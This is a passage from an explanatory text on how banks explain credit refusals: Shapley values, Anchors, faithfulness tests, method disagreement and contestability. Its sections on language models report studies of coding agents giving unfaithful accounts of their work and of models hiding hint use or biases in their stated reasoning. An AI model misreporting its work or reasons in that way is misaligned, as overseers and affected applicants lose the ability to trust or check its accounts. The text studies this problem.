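Lower income lowers the score by 5 points wherever it comes in the order. The effects of the other two inputs depend on which is added first. If the late payment is added before the higher debt, it lowers the score by 10 points, and the debt then lowers it by 20. If the debt is added first, it has no effect, because its penalty applies only when there is a late payment. Adding the late payment then lowers the score by 30 points, its own 10 plus the 20-point penalty. The late payment comes before the debt in three of the six possible orders, so averaging over all six gives −5 for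 income, −20 for the late payment and −10 for the debt.

The general formula for an input i among n inputs is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

S stands for each possible group of the other inputs, and f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have Lind's values and the rest have the reference person's. The factorials count how often each group comes before input i. With three inputs the weights are ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓, so the late payment's share is

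⅓(−10) + ⅙(−10) + ⅙(−30) + ⅓(−30) = −20

Now choose another reference person with the same income and debt, but with one late payment. This person scores 60, just enough for approval.

| | Reference with no late payments (70 points) | Reference with one late payment (60 points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Income** | −5 | −5 |
| **Late payment** | −20 | 0 |
| **Debt** | −10 | −20 |
| **Total difference** | −35 | −25 |
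| **Main reason** | Late payment | Debt |

The late payment is the main reason in one column and not a reason in the other, because Lind and the second reference person both have a late payment. Both columns are calculated correctly. A Shapley value explains the difference between two scores, so "the main reason for the refusal" has no fixed meaning until the bank says whom it is comparing her with.

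In a more realistic model, too, the explanation depends on which applicants a person is compared with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulates an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of her available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When she was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, her missed payments contributed most to her lower score. When she was compared with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers, and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average, her use of revolving credit contributed most.

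Shapley values are popular partly because of a mathematical guarantee. Lundberg and Lee show that they are the only additive attributions with three properties. The contributions add up exactly to the output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME with its usual weights lacks at least one of these properties. But the guarantee applies only after someone has defined what it means for an input to be absent. SHAP usually averages over many people instead of using a single reference person, so this choice is less visible, but someone still has to make it.

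Mixing two applications can also produce a record that no real person could have. The share of a card's credit limit in use is its balance divided by that limit, so swapping only one of the three makes them inconsistent. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the three as a single input. The number of possible mixtures also doubles with each added input, from eight with three inputs to more than a million with twenty, so software often has to estimate the values from a sample.

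Shapley values also do not show an applicant how to change the decision. When Lind is compared with the second reference person, debt is the main reason for her refusal, but cutting it to 30% would still leave her with 55 points and a refusal. The values do not show that the penalty came from debt and the late payment together, or that the threshold is 40%. They also describe the score rather than the underlying risk, and a model may give heavy weight to an input that adds little information about repayment once the rest of the applicant's record is known.

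### Anchors

The inventors of LIME later tried to deal with its unclear boundaries. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule that is enough to fix the model's decision, almost regardless of the other inputs. A rule A is an anchor for an application x if it applies to x and

P(f(z) = f(x) | A applies to z) ≥ τ

where z is a randomly altered application. The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and the threshold τ is typically 95%. The share of all altered applications to which the rule applies is its coverage. When several rules are precise enough, the one with the widest coverage is best.

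The software builds the rule one condition at a time. Suppose it finds that the bank refuses 80% of simulated applicants with a late payment, 70% of those with incomes under €50,000 and 60% of those with debt above 40%. It keeps the late payment, which has the highest precision, and tries adding each of the other conditions. Adding high debt raises the figure to 90%. Adding an income under €50,000 raises it to 100%, because nobody who meets both conditions can reach 60 points, so the search stops. To save time, the software tests more samples for the conditions that look most promising.

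Lind's anchor is therefore "at least one late payment and an income under €50,000". It does not mention debt, which was the main reason in one of the Shapley calculations. Both results are correct, because her debt lowered her score but the bank would have refused her even without it.

An anchor identifies conditions that are enough for a refusal, and it is clear to whom they apply. But an applicant who no longer meets those conditions may still be refused. If Lind's income rose to exactly €50,000, the anchor would no longer apply, yet her €20,250 debt would still exceed 40% of her income and she would have only 40 points.

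Some anchors are much more complex. For a model trained on Lending Club loans, Ribeiro and his co-authors found that a credit score of 649 or lower was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For one person with a score between 649 and 699, the anchor for a good loan also required a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Applicants close to the cut-off may need longer rules that cover few other people. An anchor can also reveal something a deployer would not want to defend. For a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, one anchor included being male and black.

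The search for an anchor is random too. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) gave the lowest of five ratings for stability to Anchors, LIME and DiCE (a widely used counterfactual method), and the second highest to SHAP. They gave Anchors the top rating for using few features. These ratings are comparative judgments based on the literature, not measurements.

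### From attributions to a list of reasons

A US lender has to turn Lind's Shapley values into the principal reasons for an adverse action notice, since a table of the values is not enough. This requires the lender to make several decisions.

The lender first chooses whom to compare the applicant with. The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or below the average for all applicants. Barocas and colleagues say it is unclear whether lenders use either method. Nair and colleagues describe a common practice of comparing applicants with someone who has nearly the best possible values, and suggest that typical values would be more reasonable.

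If each factor has its own points, the lender can calculate each factor's contribution mostly by subtraction. Lind's 20-point penalty is shared by two factors, so the lender also needs a way to divide it, such as Shapley values. The lender then combines related inputs, because two inputs that record the same missed payment could otherwise split its contribution and both rank below something less important. Finally, it sets aside factors that helped the applicant, ranks the rest, keeps about four at most and replaces the numbers with short phrases.

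With the first reference person, Lind's notice might list payment history, debt relative to income, and income. With the second, it would list only the last two, so she would never learn that the late payment mattered, even though the bank would have approved her without it. The lender's choice of reference person therefore helps determine which reasons count as principal. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a lender able to substitute a harmless reason for the real one could conceal discrimination.

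The short phrases used in notices also lose information. Barocas and his co-authors imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed five or more. An applicant whose notice lists "length of employment" could not tell whether she had been in her job too briefly or too long.

A list of principal reasons identifies the applicant's greatest weaknesses, including any she cannot change, while a counterfactual identifies a change that would have been enough for approval. Lind might want both, since she could use the list to check the bank's information and the counterfactual to plan her next application.

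### When a language model writes the reasons

A bank could also ask a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to explain the refusal. The model would produce fluent sentences from patterns in its training and whatever information the bank has given it, rather than by any of the methods above. It would not need to rerun the scoring model, compare Lind with anyone or check what would happen if her debt were lower.

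If the bank gives a language model the Shapley values and asks for a readable paragraph, an employee can compare the paragraph with the values. If it gives the language model only the application and the word "refused", the language model has to infer a reason. It might write that Lind's debt was too high relative to her income. That would be true, but the bank would still refuse her if she repaid a third of her debt.

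An explanation of a refused request can be accurate about the rule and still useless as advice, because addressing the reason it gives may not change the outcome. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines this problem in language models' explanations, using sets of rules whose correct answers a computer can work out. In six of the seven rule systems, when a refusal had two or more reasons, addressing only one left the request refused at least 96% of the time. In the seventh, the reasons shared a feature, so addressing any one of them was enough.

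A language model may also make the decision itself. The reasons it gives are then separate from the decision, written after it or alongside it, and researchers have to test whether they match what led to the decision. Research on AI programming tools suggests caution about such accounts. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 339 statements in which these tools described their own work in ways that the records contradicted or did not fully support. The researchers selected statements with such discrepancies, so the number does not show how common they are.

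An auditor who knows the scoring rule and the reference person can recalculate Lind's Shapley values and should get the same numbers. Asking the language model again would only produce another paragraph, and both paragraphs could be wrong even if they agreed.

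## How accurate are these explanations?

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model did. Suppose a bank tells Teresa Blum, a courier, that her income was too low. She might accept this without question, since couriers seldom earn much. But if the model would have given her the same score if she earned twice as much, the explanation is unfaithful. A letter that cites two recent defaults can be faithful even if the defaults belong to someone else, because the model did use them.

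Blum can judge only whether a reason is plausible. To find out whether it is faithful, somebody has to test it against the model. Researchers have proposed several such tests, but the results do not always agree.

### Three tests of faithfulness

Shanklin and colleagues compare three of these tests. All three use a score s, which is higher the more strongly the model's output supports the decision. Infidelity applies to feature attributions:

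infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Here x is the application, I is an alteration to it and φ is the list of attributions. The product φ·I is the change in score that the attributions predict for that alteration, and the square brackets contain the actual change. E averages the squared error over many alterations, so a low result is good.

The other two tests apply to a short list of reasons, R:

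sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the inputs in R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except the inputs in R)

Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the inputs listed as reasons are kept. A low result is good because it suggests those inputs were enough for the decision. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when those inputs are removed, and a high result is good because it suggests the decision depended on them. Researchers designed both tests for text, where they can delete words. In a credit application, a tester can instead replace an applicant's value with that of a reference person.

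Marta Lind, the applicant from the invented scoring rule, scored 35 points lower than the reference person with no late payments. Replacing her debt with the reference person's would narrow the gap by 20 points, and replacing her income would narrow it by only 5, so debt is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. But income is the better explanation by sufficiency, because her income alone would cause a gap of 5 points, while her debt alone would cause none, since the penalty for debt requires a late payment.

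Even Lind's Shapley values, which are correct by their own definition, have some infidelity. Replacing one input at a time narrows the gap by 5 points for income, 30 for the late payment and 20 for debt, but the Shapley values for these inputs are 5, 20 and 10. To have no infidelity, the attributions would have to equal the changes from replacing each input alone, which add up to 55 points, although the whole gap is only 35.

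Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four inputs and three rival attributions. The two reasons in R are the inputs with the highest attributions.

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12, 3, 2, 1** | 0 | 19 | 14 |
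| **2, 4, 3, 1** | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| **2, 1, 4, 3** | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each row does best on one test. Switching an input on never lowers the example model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on unusual model behavior.

The designer of such a test must choose which altered inputs to try, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published tests differ only in these choices. They argue that the tests disagree mainly because the demand for accuracy is not fully specified, rather than because some tests measure badly. When a bank gives a late payment as its reason for refusing a loan, it could mean that the refusal depended on the late payment or that the late payment was enough for a refusal. In Lind's case the first is true and the second is false, since the reference person would still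 get the loan with one late payment.

### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

The purpose of an explanation can determine some of these choices. Shanklin and colleagues examine Wells Fargo's procedure for using Shapley values to choose the reasons given in adverse action notices. The bank later filed a patent application on the procedure.

They conclude that the reference applicant should be close to the threshold for approval. A notice has to explain why the bank refused someone instead of approving her, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know where she fell short of the approval threshold, not how she compares with an excellent applicant. One of the methods in the official commentary on Regulation B also uses a reference close to the threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile on every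 input.

The procedure's treatment of joint effects is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk by 4 units, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments separately add 3 units, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 units to each factor, so a notice that lists the top two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the other two factors would lower the risk by 4 units, more than correcting anything on the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for the applicant's use of credit, she would have no reason to check it.

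Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would fix this example but fail in others. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement rule. They also leave open whether the procedure's other two choices are justified, and they do not measure how often real notices omit an important factor.

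### When methods disagree

A lender that runs several explanation methods on one refusal will often get conflicting explanations. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of data. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants. In a follow-up survey, 86% of responses about how to resolve such conflicts were either arbitrary rules, such as trusting a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing.

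In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a credit model on data from 32,581 loan applications. Eight of the ten most important inputs were the same under SHAP and LIME, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43, too weak to rule out chance. This difference may not matter to an engineer who wants a general idea of the model, but a notice to an applicant has room for about four reasons, so the ranking determines which ones the applicant sees.

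Some of the disagreement between explanation methods is noise. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. Averaging more runs would reduce this variation but not remove differences in what the methods measure. *XALIGN* (2026) proposes treating agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. On German credit data, the methods gave similar results for the length and size of a loan, among other inputs. Agreement helps an analyst decide where to look more closely, but methods that share a mistaken assumption can also agree.

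Explanations also depend on the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used SHAP to explain different models that had made the same prediction. Across 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons, the two models' rankings of the inputs differed substantially (a correlation below 0.5) in 35.4% of cases. Models of the same kind mostly agreed, while models built from decision trees often disagreed with linear ones. Each explanation can be faithful to its own model, but a lender's choice between two models can then change the reasons an applicant is given without changing her result.

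### Limits that better software cannot remove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and similar methods can fail to do better than random guessing at predicting how a model would respond to a change in an input. The proof covers a wide range of models, including ordinary neural networks.

Suppose that a model's only input is income, and that an applicant who earns €45,000 scores 5 points less than a reference person who earns €50,000. Because attributions must add up to the difference between the two scores, the attribution for income is −5. Someone who earns €46,000 might score higher than the applicant, lower or the same, and the applicant's attribution would still be −5. It depends only on the scores at the two incomes, so it doesn't show how the score changes between them.

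This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply to simple linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues also found a practical way around it: deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly with the relevant input changed. For example, a lender that wants to know whether €1,000 more would help an applicant can rerun the model with that amount added.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) identifies another limit, which arises when a model is retrained. Suppose that income and debt-to-income ratio carry almost the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mostly on the ratio. A ranking of the inputs by importance must then either change between the models or be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie and so no longer ranks every input. Caraker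 and colleagues checked their proof by computer and found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

They recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average gives a more stable picture of which information matters, but it may not describe the particular model a bank used to refuse an applicant. The theorem also concerns an input's importance across all cases, not the reasons for one refusal, so it does not prove that any individual notice is wrong. But it is a reason for caution about a notice that lists only one of two nearly interchangeable factors.

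### Choosing a convenient explanation

When several explanations are defensible, a decision-maker can choose the one that suits it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. A loan refusal is an adversarial setting because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank has a motive to give reasons that are hard to dispute.

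The bank has plenty of room to do so, because it can choose the explanation method and its settings, the model, and often the people with whom it compares the applicant. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in a set of German credit data. A bank could pick the one that made it look best without falsifying anything. Lind's bank could keep her late payment off the notice just by choosing the second reference person.

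Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions for different groups. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) also argue that post-hoc explanations cannot be used to certify that a model's reasoning is fair. They cite experiments in which researchers deliberately made SHAP and LIME produce innocent-looking explanations of discriminatory models.

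This is good advice for a regulator, but Lind cannot run the bank's model. The letter may be all she has, and even a self-serving letter might mention an entry she knows is wrong. Bordt and colleagues describe explanations in adversarial settings as either trivial or harmful, which seems too strong if the applicant only wants to know which of her records to check.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

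A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which looks like a direct account of how it reached a decision. To test such accounts, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

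In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, when a hint influenced a model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did, so developers may be able to improve it. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 13 percentage points apart.

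Readers may also see less than the researchers did. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a keyword search found acknowledgements in 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. A bank using such a model would probably send the applicant something closer to the final answer.

The steps a model writes out can also be reconstructions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of its internal workings indicated that the model had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value that would lead to 4.

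Exam questions with planted hints differ considerably from credit decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on more similar tasks, having them decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. They created pairs of applications that differed in one respect, looked for differences that systematically changed the decisions, and checked whether the models cited those differences as reasons.

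In the loan test, one version of each application included a sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 synthetic applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, it cited religion in 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by other strengths in the other. The hiring test showed unstated preferences of about three to five percentage points, including for women and for applicants with names associated with Black Americans. These effects are small, and in many other combinations the models did cite the factor. But anyone reading a single response would have seen an ordinary financial or professional reason.

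So if a language model makes the decision, its explanation is weak evidence of why it made that decision. That is a problem for a US lender, whose notice must describe the factors it actually considered. To find out whether religion affected its decisions, the lender would have to run many paired applications, which an individual applicant cannot do. The models in these experiments date from 2025 and early 2026. Newer models may give more complete explanations, so a lender would need to test the model it uses.

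A language model that only drafts the letter is easier to check, because the draft can be compared with the attributions. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four inputs with the largest attributions for an applicant and told it to describe how they affected the risk. In the case they audited, it said that three of the four had raised the applicant's risk when the attributions showed that they had lowered it. This single case with a small model shows that careful instructions are not enough to prevent such errors, but not how often they happen. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking each draft against the attributions before anyone sends it. That check would catch a reversed reason but not a misleading attribution.

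### Good enough for a credit notice?

An explanation that fails some of these tests may still be adequate for a particular purpose. Sovrano and colleagues treat legal explanations as answers to questions and assess methods separately for each duty in the AI Act, since one duty may require more faithfulness or stability than another. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly advise starting from a precise question. Whether an adverse action notice is good enough then depends on what the applicant or the public wants from it.

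An applicant looking for mistakes doesn't need exact contributions or even the right order. If Lind's late payment belongs to someone else, reading "payment history" in the notice is enough to lead her to check her credit report. The notice is therefore adequate only if the bank compares her with the first reference person rather than the second. The bank could improve the notice by testing a change to each entry in turn and adding to the notice any entry whose change would reverse the decision. This would catch Lind's late payment, but it would miss cases in which two faulty entries each triggered the same penalty.

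The notice is much less use for planning, for which Lind would need a counterfactual, however faithfully the bank ranked its reasons.

The lender's discretion matters most when notices are meant to discourage discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that anyone who tests explanations for faithfulness report and justify the choices behind the test. Lenders could do the same for their notices. A rule requiring them to set the method and the reference group before seeing any applications would leave them less room to choose a convenient reason afterwards.

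## Can a person use an explanation to overturn a wrong decision?

An explanation can show Marta Lind that the bank counted someone else's late payment against her, but she still has to persuade the bank to reverse its refusal. She therefore needs contestability (a way to challenge the decision) rather than recourse (a way to get a different decision by changing her own circumstances), because following advice to earn more would only compensate for the bank's mistake.

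Researchers have studied recourse far more than contestability. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that organisations have little incentive to help people challenge them. They think the main reason is that nobody had defined contestability precisely enough to treat it as a technical problem. In May 2026 they proposed a definition that starts from what it means for a decision to be wrong.

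### Three versions of the same decision

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. If y is 1 for a person who would repay and 0 for one who would not, and 1 also stands for approval, the normatively correct decision about person i is

d*(i) = y⁽ⁱ⁾

"Normatively" refers here to the bank's own principles, whether or not they are good ones.

Since the bank cannot see the future, it relies on information x, such as income and past payments. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with that information repays, and τ the threshold the bank has chosen. The epistemically correct decision is the one that the information supports:

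d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The bank does not know p(x) either. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and its record of the person, x̃, may contain mistakes. Its actual decision is therefore

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose that Teresa Blum would repay her loan, that 90% of people with her true record do so, and that the bank approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%. But the bank's file on her contains another person's defaults, so the model puts her chance of repaying at 55% and the bank refuses her. The refusal is wrong in both senses, because she would repay and because people with her true record repay often enough to meet the bank's threshold.

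If the defaults were Blum's and only 55% of people with such a record repaid, the refusal would be epistemically correct even if she would have repaid. A bank that sets a threshold accepts that it will turn away some people who would have repaid. It will never find out who they were, because it did not lend to them.

Freiesleben and colleagues use these definitions to distinguish four levels of contestability. The first two are grounds for reversing a decision, while the other two show only that the model is wrong about someone similar.

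| Level | What is wrong | In symbols | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normative contestability** | The decision misjudges the person | d̂(x̃) ≠ d*(i) | Evidence the bank overlooked |
| **Epistemic contestability** | The decision does not fit the person's true information | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) | Wrong data; disagreement among equally good models |
| **Somewhere contestability** | The model decides wrongly for some nearby case z | d̂(z) ≠ d(z) | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with common sense |
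| **Somewhere inaccuracy** | The model's estimate is off for some nearby case z | p̂(z) ≠ p(z) | A LIME explanation that conflicts with common sense |

Judging the bank by its own principles is useful in practice because most disputes never reach a court, and an applicant has a better chance in a negotiation if she only asks the bank to do what it already claims to do. However, the definitions do not help someone who objects to the principle itself. When the Dutch tax authority demanded back a parent's entire benefit over one small unpaid bill, it was applying its own rule. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside such ethical objections and the possibility that records of past decisions reflect discrimination.

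### Why a strange explanation is not enough

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 German credit records and found a rejected applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. The model would have approved the same person for a loan of 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money would improve this applicant's chances.

Most people would take that as proof of a mistake. Two almost identical applications should get the same decision, and nobody should become more creditworthy by asking to borrow more. These rules can have exceptions: a lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. But suppose the decision about this applicant was a mistake.

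Let x be the rejected application and c the counterfactual that the model approves. If both deserve the same decision, then the correct decisions satisfy d(x) = d(c), but the model's decisions are d̂(x) = 0 and d̂(c) = 1. One of the model's decisions must be wrong, and the explanation doesn't show which. Perhaps the bank should have approved 1,344, or refused 1,382 as well.

A simple counterexample shows how the rejected person can be the one whom the model judged correctly. Suppose a credit score x runs from 0 to 1, a person with score x repays with probability x, and the bank approves anyone above 50%. The model estimates this probability as

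p̂(x) = 2x if x < 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

It therefore approves people with scores between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone with a score of 0.2 is refused and learns that a score of 0.26 would have been enough. This exposes an error, since people who score 0.26 repay only 26% of the time. But the error favours the people who score 0.26, and the person who scored 0.2 has no claim to a loan.

A conflict with LIME proves even less. For a person with a score of 0.6, LIME would report that a higher score lowers the estimated chance of repayment, when in truth it raises it. The model's estimates are badly wrong in this region. At 0.55, for instance, it estimates 90% instead of 55%. Yet it approves everyone within 0.1 of this person, and all of those approvals are correct. The conclusion that the model is inaccurate also requires LIME's simple formula g to fit the model closely enough:

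E[(g(z) − p̂(z))²] < Var(wₖzₖ)

Here z is a randomly altered application, whose inputs must vary independently, and wₖ is the weight LIME gives to input k. The formula's average squared error must be smaller than the variation it attributes to input k. Otherwise the strange weight might be a fault in the explanation rather than the model.

An Anchors explanation is a rule that can conflict with a common-sense rule. The anchor might be that the model almost always refuses people with a late payment and an income under €50,000, while the common-sense rule is that anyone with large savings should get the loan. If enough of the nearby cases meet the conditions of both rules, the model must be refusing some people it should approve.

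The argument is less convincing here than for the other methods. If the rule about savings had no exceptions and Lind had large savings, her own refusal would be wrong, and she could prove it without an anchor. Freiesleben and colleagues avoid this result in their counterexample by choosing a person whom the common-sense rule does not cover. In practice, few credit rules hold without exception, so a bank can nearly always reply that her case is an exception.

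This example doesn't show how often explanations of real models conflict with common sense. The model that preferred the larger loan was a decision tree that Freiesleben and colleagues had let grow without limit. It classified 68% of applicants correctly, while approving everybody would have been correct for 70%. A bank's model should be more accurate, but an applicant who found a similar oddity in it would face the same problem of proof.

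### When equally good models disagree

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give different predictions for the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. It happens because the people who build a model make many choices that the data don't determine. Some are deliberate, such as the type of model, and others are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training.

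Suppose that the defaults are Blum's after all and everything in her file is correct. The bank trains 100 models by the same process, each of which passes the same accuracy test, and 70 of them would refuse her while 30 would approve her. Her record supports either an approval or a refusal. If it supports an approval, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if it supports a refusal, 30 are. At least 30% are wrong in either case. In general,

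P(d(x) ≠ d̂(x)) ≥ min{P(d̂(x) = 1), P(d̂(x) = 0)}

where the probability covers all the models that the process could have produced. For Blum, the estimated lower bound is min{0.30, 0.70} = 0.30.

This is the chance that a model drawn at random from the process would be wrong about Blum, not the chance that the bank wrongly refused her. If her record supports an approval, all 70 refusing models are wrong, including the bank's, but if it supports a refusal, none of them is. The split alone does not show which is true, and the bank could even cite the majority in its favour.

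The bound is at most 0.50, when the models split evenly. The estimate tends to be too low when the bank tests only a few models, because a small sample will usually lean one way by chance even if the true split is 50–50. With a single model, the estimate is always zero. A unanimous result does not prove the decision right, because all the models learned from the same records and may share a mistake.

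The argument assumes that the bank's information about Blum is correct. It also assumes that the bank's model is just one random draw from the process, and that the comparison models are random draws too, chosen without regard to her details. Finally, it assumes that the bank has no good reason to think its model is better than the others.

A lender could challenge any of these. It might show that its model had done better than the others on people with irregular working hours, such as couriers. It could also define the process narrowly, so that only the random starting numbers vary and the models rarely disagree. Freiesleben and colleagues want the comparison to include all plausible, high-performing models, but someone still has to decide which models are plausible.

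Another reply is that every threshold leaves some people just below it. If the 100 models all put Blum's chance of repaying between 78% and 82%, she is a borderline case, and the bank can fairly say it had to draw the line somewhere. If their estimates range from 40% to 95%, the bank knows very little about applicants like her. The models could split 70–30 in both cases, but the bank has a much stronger reason to reconsider her application in the second.

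### When the facts are wrong or incomplete

An applicant has a more direct argument when the decision used wrong data. If Lind proves that the late payment is not hers, the bank can run its scoring rule on the corrected application, and she passes with 65 points. In symbols, d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x̃), where x is her true record and x̃ is the one the bank used. The bank must then accept that it should have approved her, unless it doubts the rule it uses for everyone.

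However, a correction only helps if it changes the result. If the bank had recorded Lind's debt as 45% of her income when it was 30%, correcting the error would raise her score from 35 points to 55, which is still too low for the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the information used about them and to have what-if access, which would let them try a limited number of alternative inputs and see how the model's output changes. Lind would then know whether the mistake had changed the decision before she started looking for old bank statements.

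An applicant may also have information that the model never used. Blum might show that both defaults date from a month in hospital and that she has since paid the bills in full. If E stands for this additional evidence, it justifies a reversal when

d_X(x) ≠ d_{X,E}(x, e)

which means that the correct decision changes once the bank takes e into account. The same applies to a student accused of cheating who can produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. This is usually as close as anyone can get to showing that a decision was normatively wrong. A person who would have repaid only because she was about to win the lottery has no evidence to offer.

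Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, as long as the bank estimates the probabilities perfectly. The proof seems to hold only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 90%, and it has 200 applicants who all appear to have a 92% chance. It approves everyone, and 16 do not repay. New evidence then shows that half of them have a 99% chance and the other half 85%. The bank now approves the first 100, one of whom does not repay, and refuses the other 100, 85 of whom would have repaid. It therefore makes 86 wrong decisions instead of 16.

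The bank may still be better off, because a default usually costs it far more than a lost customer. Considering more evidence therefore makes sense if mistakes are weighted by their cost to the decision-maker, but it doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful refusals.

A real bank also doesn't have a model for every kind of evidence. Blum would have to argue that her month in hospital changes her risk, and a member of staff would have to decide how much. The dispute then becomes a negotiation, with the weaknesses of human review that Green and others have documented.

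### Does the law already provide this evidence?

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU may already have rights to all of this under the GDPR. The right to express a point of view would cover additional evidence. The right to an explanation could include what-if access and information about how far equally good models disagree. They also cite Recital 71, which calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors.

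The case for what-if access is fairly good, since the CJEU has accepted that an explanation could describe how far a change in a person's data would have changed the result. Requiring a lender to train 100 models would go much further, and a non-binding recital is weak support for that requirement.

Such duties would also be expensive, and what-if access could expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues accept this but argue that the right to contest could become meaningless without such evidence. They also doubt that an organisation should automate a decision if it cannot afford to support challenges to it.

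### Enough for a review, or enough for a reversal?

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for contestability in their August 2026 paper. They distinguish information sufficient to start a review from information sufficient to overturn the decision, and they count a decision as contestable if a person has enough to start a review. The applicant who asked for 1,344 might well have enough. The oddity would be a reasonable ground for asking somebody to look at the file, though it would not entitle the applicant to a loan.

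They then consider three kinds of mistake to see whether counterfactuals can provide such information. The first is discrimination. Kenji, an imaginary job applicant, learns that an employer would have interviewed him if he had one more year of experience. It may also be true that the employer would have interviewed him if he were white. Software that looks for the smallest change might report only the year of experience, so he would never learn that his race also made a difference. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on any counterfactual involving a characteristic the employer is not allowed to consider, even if it was not the main reason for his rejection.

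Finding every change that would have reversed a decision takes many tests, because characteristics can matter in combination. A rejected candidate might still have been rejected if only her race or only her sex were different, but she might have got an interview as a white man. Testing every combination takes three tests for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten, even if each characteristic has only one alternative.

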